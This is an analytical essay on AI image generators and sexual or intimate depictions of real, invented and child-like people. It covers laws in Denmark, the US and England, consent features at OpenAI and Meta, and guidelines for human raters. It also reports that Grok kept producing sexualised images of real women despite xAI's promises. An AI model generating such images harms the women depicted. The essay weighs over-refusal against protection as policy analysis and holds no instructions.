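### Rights over an ordinary likeness

All these laws concern intimate images, so none applies if a colleague makes a realistic picture showing the accountant drunk at a client's office. She might sue for libel if people believe it. The American right of publicity would probably not help, because the colleague isn't selling anything. But according to Wiley Rein, states are increasingly passing broader laws against AI impersonation.

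Denmark has proposed the simplest rule. In June 2025 its government announced a cross-party agreement to change copyright law so that nobody could share realistic digital imitations of another person's face, body or voice without consent. The government published a draft for consultation that summer, with a planned start date of 31 March 2026. The draft covered everyone, famous or not, extended the protection for 50 years after death, and made exceptions for satire and parody. It applied to sharing a fake with the public but not to making one, so it would help the accountant only after the colleague had shared the picture publicly.

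US senators reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in April 2025, and it went to committee. The bill would give every American a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance, with exceptions for news, commentary, satire and documentaries. Actors and musicians campaigned for it, and much of the bill reflects their interests by dealing with licences and heirs, which matter little to most private individuals.

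The DEFIANCE Act is narrower, covering only sexual fakes. It would let the depicted person sue anyone who shares a fake or makes one in order to share it, which would settle the question that the 2022 law left open. The Senate passed it without opposition in July 2024, but the House did not vote on that version. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, during the outcry over Grok, and sent it to the House.

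A right to sue is less useful when the victim doesn't know who is responsible. More than half of victims don't know who targeted them, according to testimony quoted in Minnesota's court filing. A right to sue the service that made the picture would help them more, but it again raises the question of how a service can know whether the person depicted has agreed.

### How a service can ask

OpenAI's cameo feature for Sora let the depicted person decide who could use her likeness. To register, she recorded a short video of her face and voice, then chose whether to allow only herself, people she approved, or everyone. She could see the videos others made with her likeness, including drafts, and could delete them or withdraw her permission later.

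This opt-in is the best evidence of consent a company is likely to get, since it comes from the person depicted and she can change her mind. It is weaker evidence that she consents to any particular video. Someone who opens her cameo to everyone because she enjoys seeing herself ride a dinosaur has not agreed to appear in a stranger's fetish video. OpenAI therefore kept extra filters for videos of real people, including one against "racy" material, even after the person had opted in.

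Cameo, a company that sells video greetings from celebrities, sued OpenAI over the name of Sora's consent feature, and OpenAI began calling it "characters". In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the Sora app. Neither event is evidence that the consent system failed, but registering with Sora did not protect people on any other service.

Meta chose the opposite default in July 2026 with its new image model, Muse Image, which let users put any adult with a public Instagram account into a picture by tagging the account. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* reported that Meta did not notify the people depicted, who had to opt out if they objected. The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and its policy director J.B. Branch said people should not wake up to find their face has become "raw material for someone else's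 AI experiment". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members how to opt out.

Meta defended the tool by saying it had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Those protections, if they worked, would reassure someone who feared a fake nude, but Branch objected to any use of people's faces without their permission, however harmless the result. Making an account public lets strangers look at its photographs, but most people who did so before July 2026 can hardly have meant to let strangers make new images from them.

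The lack of notice is the weakest part of the design. Suppose 100 people have public accounts, 40 of them would object, and a quarter of those find the setting in time. Strangers can then depict 30 people against their wishes. An opt-in rule would reduce that number to zero, but users could no longer depict most of the 60 who wouldn't have minded, because few people bother to opt in. That would be a loss to users and presumably a larger one to Meta, which needs people to use the feature. Notifying people whenever someone depicts them would keep much of the benefit and let more of the 40 object, although only after the first picture. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI lab, told Axios that the company was being "thoughtful" about what to do next, but it had not changed the policy at that point.

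The simplest way to check for consent is a checkbox on which the user declares that the depicted person has agreed. Yet in one study cited in Minnesota's filing, fewer than half of "nudify" apps, which are among the services that most need such a check, asked about consent at all. A checkbox also records only what the user claims, and someone willing to make a fake nude of a colleague will tick it whether or not the colleague agreed.

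A consent tick-box may still remind a careless user that he needs permission, and make it harder for him to tell a court later that he never thought about consent. But ticking it does not help him find out whether the depicted person agrees, so it should do little to make his belief in her consent reasonable under English law. A supplier that relied on the box alone would also struggle to show that it had taken all reasonable steps, because it could have sent her a link asking for her consent.

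### Refusing everyone

A service that hasn't asked about consent, or can't trust the answer, can refuse a whole class of edits for all real people, as X did with its bikini rule for Grok. The service can apply such a rule without evidence about consent, and it would have protected the accountant from her colleague without her having to do anything.

It also stops people from editing pictures of themselves. The accountant might upload a photograph of herself in jeans to see how a bikini would look on her before she orders it. This would wrong nobody. The English creation offence covers only images of *another* person, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts people who publish intimate images of themselves. But the service receives a photograph of a clothed woman and a request to show more of her, just as it would if the colleague had uploaded the same photograph.

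Suppose the service receives 1,000 such requests, 600 from people editing their own pictures and 400 from people editing someone else's without permission. Refusing every request gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%, with 600 over-refusals. The service could instead ask each user for a live selfie and compare it with the upload. With only one comparison per user, hardly any of the 400 would pass by chance. If half of the 600 agreed to have their faces scanned and the software recognised 98% of those, 294 would get their edited picture and 306 would still be refused.

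A selfie check is a clear improvement, but it has drawbacks. The service would collect face scans from people who only wanted to try on swimwear, and a determined user might fool the camera with a recording. The check also can't help a photographer whose model has agreed to the edit, unless the service contacts the model too. It still seems worth offering for bikini edits. A mistake with a nude does far more damage, so a company could reasonably decide not to offer nude edits at all, even though that would inconvenience some people.

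Minnesota's ban would take the choice away. The state's definition of an intimate part includes the buttocks and the inner thigh, so turning jeans into a bikini could count as nudifying, and the accountant's proof that she is the woman in the photograph would make no difference. xAI disabled nudification for users in the state after the law took effect. According to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, xAI reported that its moderation of those users' image-editing prompts then rose by more than 10%. xAI was trying to overturn the law, and its figure doesn't separate edits of users' own photographs from edits of other people's.

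Published error rates can miss people who are blocked from using their own photographs. OpenAI reported that in its test of sexual content involving real likenesses, Sora's filters let through 97.6% of the permitted videos and blocked 98.4% of the forbidden ones. It measured both rates on finished videos, but at launch it also restricted uploads of photographs that showed realistic people. If Sora rejected someone's photograph of herself at upload, no video was made from it, so the rejection isn't counted in the 2.4% of permitted videos that the filters wrongly blocked.

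## Fictional characters and people who do not exist

If the woman on the beach is invented, there is no one whose consent is needed. A sexual picture of her falls under the ordinary rules on adult content, which exist mostly to keep such material away from children and from adults who don't want to see it.

### Imaginary adults

In January 2026, as X stopped Grok from putting real people into bikinis, Elon Musk described a looser rule for people who don't exist. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that, with adult settings on, Grok would allow American users "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", about as much as an R-rated film shows. The Tatva (2026) reported that critics worried about the distinction because users could still make much the same pictures with invented characters.

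The principle is defensible because a topless picture of an invented woman wrongs no depicted person, and cinemas have shown real actresses topless for decades. But whether someone is "imaginary" depends on facts outside the picture. Grok's filters have to infer it, and a wrong guess does more damage than it would under a total ban on nudity.

Suppose users make 500 attempts to get nude pictures of real people. One filter detects real people and misses 10% of them, another detects nudity and misses 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. A service that bans all nudity can run both filters, so only two or three pictures get through (500 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 2.5). A service that allows nudes of imaginary people can't block a picture for nudity alone, so it has to rely on the first filter, and 50 get through. In practice the filters' mistakes would probably overlap more than this, which would narrow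 the gap, but the ban would still protect real people better, though it would also prevent an illustrator from getting a nude for a book cover.

The rule also requires an *adult*, and software often misjudges how old someone looks.

When Reuters journalists asked Grok for sexualised pictures of real people, some of the failed requests produced "different and apparently AI-generated people" instead. That spares the person in the uploaded photograph, unless the substitute looks like him or the user posts the image under his name.

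### Invented children in American law

American law on sexual pictures of children depends heavily on whether the child is real. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban the sale of sexual images of real children even if the images are not obscene, because making them involves abuse and the images are a lasting record of it. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court let states punish people for keeping such images at home.

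Congress tried to extend this treatment to invented children in 1996, when it banned any sexual image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court said that *Ferber* was about how the pictures were made, and that making a wholly computer-generated one involves no child abuse. The ban also covered young-looking adult actors, and the Court worried that it could reach films such as *Traffic* and *American Beauty*. The Court did not rule on pictures that alter innocent photographs of real children, because the challengers had not contested that part of the law.

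Congress tried again with the PROTECT Act of 2003. It created an offence covering obscene pictures "of any kind", including drawings and cartoons, that show minors, whether or not the minors exist. The Act also rewrote the earlier ban to cover computer images "indistinguishable from" those of a real child, but allowed defendants a defence if they could prove that no real child was involved. A case about an invented child therefore usually depends on whether the picture is obscene.

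The test for obscenity comes from *Miller v. California* (1973). A picture is obscene only if the average person, applying community standards, would find that as a whole it appeals to a prurient interest (roughly, an unhealthy interest in sex). It must also show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues point out that these judgments depend on context, which nobody can determine from the image alone. Juries in two towns could reach different verdicts on the same picture, and a safety filter can hardly apply the test.

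*United States v. Anderegg* concerned whether someone may keep such pictures at home. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children, and that he sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with sending them to a child under 16. They conceded that the images depict no actual child (Lee, 2026, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*). Anderegg relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a man had the right to keep obscene films in his home.

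On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. The government had argued that Anderegg's case differed from *Stanley* because his laptop and software had crossed state lines. According to the opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed them too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only pictures of adults, but the judges read it as a decision about the home, whatever the pictures showed. *Osborne* did not help the government because it rested on protecting real children. The Supreme Court had rejected the remaining arguments in 2002, and a lower court can't overrule it.

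As a result, a jury may still convict Anderegg of making the images on his laptop, even though he had a constitutional right to keep them there. Two of the three judges wrote separately that guidance from the Supreme Court would help, given how far the technology has advanced since 2002. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also called on the Court to clarify the law.

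The ruling may matter less than it seems, because prosecutors can often bring a charge other than possession. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit rejected a constitutional challenge from a man convicted of *receiving* obscene anime images of children. It held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children are real or fictional. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), his lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court to take the case, which they said concerned a hand-drawn cartoon with no real or real-looking person in it.

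### Photographs and drawings in England and Wales

English law depends less on whether the child exists than on whether the picture looks like a photograph. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers any indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, meaning an image that appears to be a photograph, and an erotic pose can be enough to make it indecent.

The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers drawings, cartoons and unrealistic computer images. It makes possessing a "prohibited image" of a child a crime, but sets a higher threshold. The image must be pornographic, and it must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. It must also either focus on the child's genitals or anal region or show one of the sexual acts that the Act lists, so an erotic pose alone is not enough.

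The table shows how the two systems treat sexual pictures of an invented child.

| | Photorealistic image | Drawing or cartoon |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law: usual test | Obscene | Obscene |
| US federal law: making to distribute, or sharing | Crime | Crime |
| US federal law: keeping at home | Crime, but protected under *Anderegg* in three states | Crime, but *Anderegg*'s reasoning would seem to protect it too |
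| England and Wales: test | Indecent | Pornographic, obscene and with specified content |
| England and Wales: keeping at home | Crime, up to five years in prison | Crime, up to three years in prison |

An image generator can make the same scene look like a photograph, a glossy 3D render or a pencil sketch, and some renders will fall close to the line drawn by English law. A company can avoid deciding which side they fall on by refusing sexual pictures of children in every style. It would refuse some lawful pictures, but it would not need to guess what a jury in Wisconsin or Leeds would decide.

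### Harm without a depicted victim

Legislators still have to decide whether to punish people for sexual pictures of children who don't exist. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) review the evidence, reject the view that such pictures are harmless, and identify seven kinds of actual or potential harm. Portnoff works for the child-protection nonprofit Thorn but contributed in a personal capacity.

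Much of their best evidence concerns real children. Offenders have made new images of known abuse victims, and teenagers have made fake nudes of classmates. Of the reports of financial sexual extortion of minors in which the tactics could be identified, 11% involved threats that used fabricated sexual images of the child. This evidence is a strong reason to ban fakes of real children, but it supports a ban on images of invented children only indirectly, since an apparently invented child may closely resemble a real one and neither the police nor a moderator may be able to tell.

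The picture may also draw on images of real children in the generator's training data. In 2023 a researcher found links to abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion captioned images, and early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on data that included some illegal material. The collection's creators later released a cleaned version. Using a record of someone's abuse to build a product seriously wrongs that person. But this objection applies to everything the generator makes, including landscapes, so it doesn't explain what is special about a sexual picture of an invented child.

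The argument is stronger when someone adapts a generator by training it on abuse images to make more of them. The concurring judges in *Anderegg* raised the possibility that demand for generated images could create demand for real ones to train on, which would bring back the concern in *Osborne*, but they had no evidence of this in the case before them. A generator can also combine what it has learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. Removing abuse images from the training data would therefore answer this objection, but people could still generate abuse images.

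Ó Ciardha and colleagues also worry that generated images make abuse seem normal and lead some viewers towards contact with children. They cite research on people who already use abuse material, in which more frequent use and more extreme material were correlated with a higher likelihood of seeking contact. This may be because people who are already more inclined to abuse children look at more images. The review also reports that some offenders discuss sharing generated images as a gateway to real ones, which is evidence of what they intend but not of how often it works.

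The *Anderegg* judges reviewed some of the research and found it inconclusive. They cite a US Sentencing Commission finding that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during that offence. This figure can't show that the pictures came first, and it describes people the police caught, who may be unrepresentative. In an earlier report, the commission said most research suggested that viewing such material does not by itself cause people to commit sex offences.

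The burden on investigators is easier to demonstrate. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online, received 380% more reports containing actionable AI-generated material in 2024 than in the year before. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that reports from technology companies don't always say whether an image is AI-generated, partly because a company that wrongly labels a real child as fake could delay a rescue.

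If a police unit can examine 200 images a week and receives 150, all of real children, it can examine them all. If 250 convincing fakes also arrive and the unit can't tell them apart in advance, it can examine only half of the 400, and about 75 images of real children will have to wait. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to let the government suppress lawful speech merely because it resembles unlawful speech, but few fakes could have fooled an investigator then. This delay in examining images of real children now seems to me the best argument for banning photorealistic fakes. It hardly applies to drawings, because investigators don't mistake a cartoon for a picture of a real child they need to find.

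But a ban can also cover work of real value. A survivor might draw a memoir of her own abuse, or a novelist might want an illustration that helps readers understand what happened to a character. American obscenity law protects such work in principle through its exception for serious value, but an artist may not want to risk prison on a jury's judgment of that value. This argument is stronger for drawings than for photorealistic images, which artists rarely need.

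Some philosophers have also suggested that images made without real children could prevent abuse by giving people with a sexual interest in children an outlet. Population studies offer limited support. Some found less sexual offending where pornography, including abuse material, became easier to get, but many other things change in a country over the same years. The Supreme Court made the related argument that few pornographers would risk prison by abusing real children if generated images were perfect substitutes. Ó Ciardha and colleagues answer that generated images involve real children too, and that private, unlimited use is nothing like a clinic supplying a drug in measured doses. They leave open whether other, carefully controlled synthetic material could help certain people avoid offending.

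The evidence on both escalation and substitution is thin, so much depends on who has to prove what. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say that calling the images harmless is an extraordinary claim that demands "extraordinary evidence". The Supreme Court put the burden on the government, which would have to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between the images and abuse. Child-protection experts can reasonably be more cautious than a court deciding whether to imprison someone. A company can be more cautious still, because nobody goes to prison when it refuses an image.

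### Real people behind fictional characters

The law on intimate images often treats a cartoon of a real person as if it showed a fictional one. The American offence and the English creation offence both cover only realistic fakes, so a colleague who makes a nude cartoon of the accountant would probably commit neither, even if everyone in the office knows who it is.

WIRED found in June 2026 that Grok's image tool was still producing sexualised pictures and videos of famous women, some stylised and some photorealistic, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026).

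A cartoon style prevents deception, so it works as a compromise for political satire, but it does much less to prevent humiliation. A nude cartoon of the accountant humiliates her whether or not anyone mistakes it for a photograph, so a rule against sexual pictures of real people should apply regardless of style. English law partly does this for children. Under the 1978 Act, a tracing or other image derived from a photograph counts as a photograph, so turning an indecent photograph of a child into a drawing does not move it into the more lenient category.

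A character can also have a living actor's face. A user who asks for the pirate Jack Sparrow will probably get an image that looks like Johnny Depp, even without typing his name. Depp agreed to play the pirate in certain films, but that doesn't mean he agreed to appear in whatever scene the user has in mind.

In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), two actors from the television series *Cheers* sued a company that had licensed the series for a chain of airport bars and installed robots resembling their characters. The Ninth Circuit, the US federal appeals court for the western states, held that an actor keeps the right to control commercial use of his likeness even when he plays a character that someone else owns. The same approach suits image filters. A filter should treat a picture as showing a real person if viewers would recognise the actor, but it can treat a character identifiable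 only by a mask and cape as fictional.

This is more serious when a child actor played the character. Even if the performer is now 35, a sexual picture of the character she played at 12 still shows a child. US federal law also protects someone whose image as a minor was used to make the picture, even after she has grown up.

Some users insist that a childlike character is an adult, such as a 1,000-year-old vampire in the body of a ten-year-old. English law on prohibited images goes by the impression the picture conveys, so the vampire counts as a child if she looks like one. Companies should do the same. Otherwise anyone could evade the rule by claiming a higher age. A stated age should count only when it is *lower* than the apparent one. This rule burdens artists who draw adults in styles with large eyes and small bodies. A filter can reduce that burden by assessing proportions, clothes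 and setting together, but some adult characters will remain ambiguous, and refusing sexual pictures of them seems acceptable.

### Characters with owners

A generator may also refuse to draw a fictional character because somebody owns the copyright. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney for reproducing characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions, and in September Warner Bros. Discovery brought a similar suit over Superman, Batman and others. The studios objected to unlicensed copying, regardless of what the characters were shown doing. A picture of Darth Vader may infringe copyright even if it doesn't humiliate or deceive anyone.

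When OpenAI launched its Sora video app at the end of that September, users could generate characters unless the rights holders opted out, but living people had to opt in. Rights holders protested, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them more control over their characters, closer to the opt-in rule for people. In December Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora. The licence did not include the likenesses or voices of actors, including those who had played the characters.

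Copyright gives a studio control over its characters that resembles a person's authority over her own face, but copyright protects an investment. A studio can sell the right, and it eventually expires. The 1928 version of Mickey Mouse, for example, entered the public domain in the United States in 2024. Anyone testing a generator for over-refusal should count copyright refusals separately. Otherwise a generator that refuses to draw Darth Vader in his garden will seem overcautious about harm, when the company behind it was only trying to avoid a copyright lawsuit from Disney.

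## Writing the guideline and asking people to label

An image company's policy staff have to turn these distinctions into a guideline that raters can apply quickly. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports that paid raters took an average of 37 minutes to rate about 55 AI-generated images, or 40 seconds each. In that time, a rater looking at the woman on the beach would have to decide whether she exists, how old she is, whether she is well known and whether she agreed. The rater can't tell most of this from the picture alone, so the staff also have to decide what else to show the rater and what the rater should assume when information is missing. Mistakes in these decisions spread because companies train filters on the labels and researchers use similar labels to count abuse on platforms such as X.

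### What the rater can see

A rater who sees only the finished picture can't tell whether it shows the user's colleague or an invented woman, and has to give both the same label. The rater's file should therefore include the user's request and any source photograph and, on a social media platform, the caption and account name.

Seeing the request changes how people judge a picture. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied the comments that raters left on the same images in *Just a strange pic*. One image, made from a request for red paint over a sleeping man, looked like a bloody corpse. Most raters still marked it as violent, but several wrote that the request explained the image, and one warned that "without the explanations people will think its blood stains".

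Raters also judged the request, even though the researchers had asked them about the image. "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is," one wrote. A single label can't record both judgments. If a user asks for a nude of a colleague by name and gets a picture of a stranger, the request is an attempt to wrong her, even though the picture may not show a real person. Raters should label the request and the picture separately.

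Showing raters more also harms the depicted person. Each rater who opens a fake nude of the colleague is another stranger who has seen it, and if the file includes her name, that stranger also knows who she is. Rastogi et al. hid each image until the rater chose to look at it, to spare raters distress. The same design could protect the colleague, because a rater who reads a request to undress the woman in an uploaded photograph can usually label it without opening the result.

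### When the facts are unclear

Rastogi and colleagues let raters answer "unsure", which is sensible in research. A company still has to block or allow the picture, and if its guideline doesn't specify which to do when a rater is unsure, each rater will invent a rule.

Age is the easiest case, because raters can treat anyone whose age is in doubt as a child. Fame is harder because raters tend to judge it by whether they recognise the person. A rater in Ohio may recognise a contestant on an American dating show but not Slovenia's health minister. It is better to give raters a test whose answer they can look up, such as whether the person holds or seeks public office, and to let them search for a name but not for a face, because face searches often return the wrong person.

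If the rater still can't tell, they should treat the person depicted as private. This will sometimes block a satirist's joke about an obscure official, but the satirist can appeal. Mistakenly treating a private person as public exposes someone who may never learn that the picture exists, and so may never appeal.

### Whose harm the rater should judge

Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found each image and how harmful other people would find it. Both questions are about viewers. On average, raters scored harm to others higher. Nobody told them whom to imagine, so they presumably had different people in mind.

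The instructions, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, also asked raters to draw on their "unique values" and personal experience. That suits a study of how opinions differ, but it would make a poor guideline, because a rater's own values have nothing to do with whether the person depicted agreed. A rater who dislikes swimwear would flag all five versions of the beach picture, and one relaxed about nudity might pass a fake nude of the colleague.

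When the raters gave reasons, they could tick violence, sexual content, stereotypes or hatred, or some other harm, which they then had to explain. There was no box for a real person who had not consented or for someone who might be a child, so a rater who noticed one of these had to type it in.

It seems better to ask raters for facts and let policy staff decide how serious each combination of facts is, since they can decide it once and defend the decision. Raters asked how badly a picture would hurt the person in it would have to guess, and the experiments described below suggest that their guesses depend on things that shouldn't matter. Flynn and colleagues connect the harm their interviewees described to the images' realism, persistence and rapid circulation. Without guessing how the person feels, a rater can judge whether a picture looks real, and the platform can check its records to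 see how far it has spread.

### A model guideline

A short guideline for a general image service could have six instructions:

1. Read the request and look at any source photograph before you open the picture. Label the request and the picture separately.
2. Treat the person as real if the user uploaded a photograph of them, named or described a particular person, or presented the picture as showing one. Otherwise treat them as invented.
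3. Treat the person as a child if their appearance, the request or the source photograph suggests that they are under 18. Ignore any claim that a childlike character is older.
4. Treat a real adult as a public figure only if you can confirm that they hold or seek public office or are nationally known. If in doubt, treat them as private.
5. Count consent only if the service has confirmed it with the depicted person. The user's word is not enough.
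6. Leave aside whether the picture offends you. If these instructions don't settle the label, pass the file to a specialist.

Applied to the five people in the original example, they give these labels:

| Depicted person | What the file contains | Picture in swimwear | Sexual picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Her name in the request | Allow a cartoon; block a realistic picture unless she agreed | Block in any style |
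| Colleague | An uploaded photograph and no word from her | Block | Block in any style |
| 15-year-old | An uploaded photograph and a mention of her school year | Block | Block and send to the child-safety team |
| Invented adult | A description, with no name or photograph | Allow | Apply the ordinary rules on adult content |
| Cartoon character | The character's name | Allow | Block if the character looks or is under 18; otherwise apply the ordinary rules |

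The first row is the most debatable. It stops a satirist from making a realistic picture of the head of state on holiday during a crisis, and a company that cared more about satire could allow one with a visible label. The fourth row has a gap. A user can describe a real woman in detail without saying that she exists, and the rater will pass the result unless somebody recognises her.

### Do people think fame reduces the harm?

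Psychologists have tested how members of the public judge sexual fakes of different people, usually by giving them short stories that differ in one detail. These participants had no guideline, so the results show what views raters are likely to hold before they read one.

Two British experiments from 2022 concern celebrities. In the first, reported in *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy*, Fido, Rao and Harper gave 290 people a story about Taylor, who is attracted to Ashley, makes fake pornographic videos of Ashley and shares them with friends. Ashley was either a barista or a celebrity known for acting and singing. Participants thought the celebrity would suffer less harm than the barista, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), which is a small to moderate effect.

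Nearly all of the difference came from men, who rated the harm to the celebrity 0.82 points lower. Among women the gap was 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance. Men also thought the act less criminal when the victim was famous.

In the second experiment, 364 people each read six stories in which "you" make a sexual fake of a named film star, a friend or a stranger found on social media, and either keep it or share it. When the fake was shared, participants rated the harm at about 4.9 out of 7 for the star and 6.0 for both the friend and the stranger. This gap is larger, but the stories differed in more than fame. For instance, the friend had known "you" for nearly ten years and had once kissed you. The story about Ashley is better evidence of the effect of fame because only a few words changed between its versions.

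Neither experiment shows that people generally blame celebrities more. In the first, fame made almost no overall difference to blame (0.04 points). In the second, participants blamed the stranger very slightly more than the star (0.07 points).

*Judgement Differences of Types of Image-Based Sexual Harassment and Abuse* (Fido, Rushton and colleagues, 2024) summarises the 2022 work as finding that celebrity victims were "blamed more", which doesn't match the 2022 tables. It then reports three new studies. One, with 261 people, did not vary fame. Another, with 237, varied whether the *perpetrator* was famous and found no effect. The third gave 207 people a story about a business consultant or a celebrity who suffered domestic abuse, sexual abuse or the sharing of an intimate image. The victim's fame explained at most 0.5% of the variation in blame, perceived criminality or expected harm, and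 none of these effects was statistically significant.

The researchers offer two explanations for the change. Participants may have felt no connection to an unnamed, hypothetical celebrity, or the public may have become more sympathetic to victims. The first explanation is weak because fame made a difference in the Ashley experiment, even though Ashley was also hypothetical and had only an invented first name. The second is possible, but comparing the two papers can't establish it because their stories and kinds of participants differed.

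The sample could also explain the result. In the third study 79% of participants were women, and in 2022 women had barely distinguished between the barista and the celebrity. If both sexes had reacted as they did in 2022, the overall gap in harm would have been only about 0.3 points (0.79 × 0.15 + 0.21 × 0.82), which would be easy to miss with 207 participants. Only about 43 participants were men, or about seven for each version of the story. Also, none of the stories was about a deepfake.

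More recent evidence suggests that the victim's identity still matters. *'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents strongly condemned AI-generated sexual images, but thought it more unacceptable to target an intimate partner than a celebrity. Targeting a partner is also a betrayal of trust, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fame. As in 2022, people objected less to images made only for personal use than to images made for sharing.

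Celebrities' public statements give little reason to think that fame protects them. *What do you expect?* (2026) analyses statements by nine targets of fake intimate images, eight of them women, including what they said about the obstacles to getting help. Celebrities who speak out may be the ones who suffered most, but the guideline still correctly blocks a sexual fake of a head of state as firmly as one of a colleague, whatever a male rater might feel about it.

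### Sex, race and the person judging

The most informative experiment kept the picture nearly constant. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,925 adults one of six AI-generated nudes, which depicted a Black, East Asian or white woman or man. The three women's bodies differed only in skin tone, as did the three men's. Nobody in the pictures was real, but the researchers asked participants to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photo from social media, undressed the person with an app and posted the result.

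On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the harm of creating the fake slightly higher when it depicted a woman (4.17) than a man (4.04), a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. The rater's sex mattered about twice as much. Women gave an average rating of 4.23 and men 3.98, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. Americans saw less harm than Britons or Australians and blamed the depicted person more. On this evidence, changing who rates the images could affect a company's labels more than changing the sex of the person depicted.

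The depicted person's race made no overall difference. However, Americans thought creating the fake harmed the Black woman less (3.78) than the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11). The researchers had predicted this before collecting the data, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they had predicted the same for sharing the fake and didn't find it. If the result holds up, an American company that removed only pictures with an average harm score of 4 or more would take down the fake of the white woman and leave up the one of the Black woman.

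People may also forget that a deepfake can use two real people, one for the face and one for the body. In *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims*, 321 participants read about a victim whose face or body someone had used, and who was or wasn't a sex worker. They thought the act equally criminal in every version, but their judgements of blame and harm varied with the victim. If a guideline refers only to "the person in the picture", most raters will think of the person whose face is shown.

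Another approach is to make the participant the depicted person. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 Americans about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. The scenarios varied in who made the video and who saw it. For example, a friend might make a video of you dancing and send it to a group chat you are in, or post it publicly, or a stranger might make it. Respondents strongly opposed creating and sharing intimate fakes, especially those showing sexual acts, but some were more accepting of people seeking them out. Flynn and colleagues mention an American survey in which people who found it acceptable to create a deepfake most often said that it did no harm.

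Borrowing this method and telling raters to imagine themselves in the picture would direct their attention to the right person. But a rater who wouldn't mind being seen in a bikini still wouldn't know whether the colleague minds.

### 637 raters and 1,000 images

Image-labelling studies use ratings of many pictures instead of reactions to a story. In the largest relevant study, Rastogi and colleagues at Google built the DIVE dataset. They recruited raters in the United States and Britain from 30 groups, one for each combination of two sexes, three age ranges and five ethnic categories. After excluding careless raters, they had 31,980 ratings of 1,000 images by 637 people. Raters saw each image with the request that produced it, and people from 20 to 30 of the groups rated each one.

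Their agreement was 0.24. Rastogi and colleagues cite Klaus Krippendorff's work for this measure, and his statistic, alpha, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Suppose two raters each label ten pictures as harmful or harmless. They agree that two are harmful and six are harmless, and disagree about the other two, so their observed disagreement is 0.20. Of their 20 labels, 6 are "harmful" and 14 are "harmless". Two labels drawn at random from the 20 would differ with probability 2 × 6/20 × 14/19, or about 0.44. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.44, or about 0.55.

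Now suppose that they agree on eight harmless pictures, disagree about two, and never agree that a picture is harmful. They still agree 80% of the time. But only 2 of the 20 labels are "harmful", so the disagreement expected by chance falls to 0.19, and alpha falls just below zero. Two people who each flagged one picture at random would agree about as often. Pictures that wrong a particular person are rare among everything a service produces, so a company could report that its raters agree 99% of the time even if they never agree that a fake of a colleague is harmful.

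An alpha of 0.24 means that the raters disagreed roughly three quarters as much as chance would predict. This figure overstates how much people disagree about ordinary images, because the researchers deliberately favoured images that had divided earlier raters.

Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. The probability that a random woman rated harm to herself higher than a random man rated harm to himself was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black raters compared with white raters, it was 0.57. Age made almost no difference on its own, but young Black raters agreed with one another noticeably more than with everyone else.

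Wang and colleagues analyzed 5,372 comments in which raters justified their scores. A third of raters left no comments, so those who commented more are overrepresented. Raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion, often in response to violence or to faces that the generator had distorted. Some took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while others dismissed it as bad drawing. Many worried about someone else, such as a viewer who had survived sexual harassment at work. When a picture contained both nudity and a stereotype, raters tended to focus on the nudity.

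Groups of raters seem to have different standards in general, rather than a special sensitivity to pictures of people like themselves. When Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual and gender-related images, the difference between women's and men's rating patterns hardly changed. Removing 200 images about race or nationality also made almost no difference to the gap between white raters and the rest. One of the exceptions was an image whose request involved a racial slur against Black people, which every Black rater labeled "safe" and every other rater labeled "unsafe".

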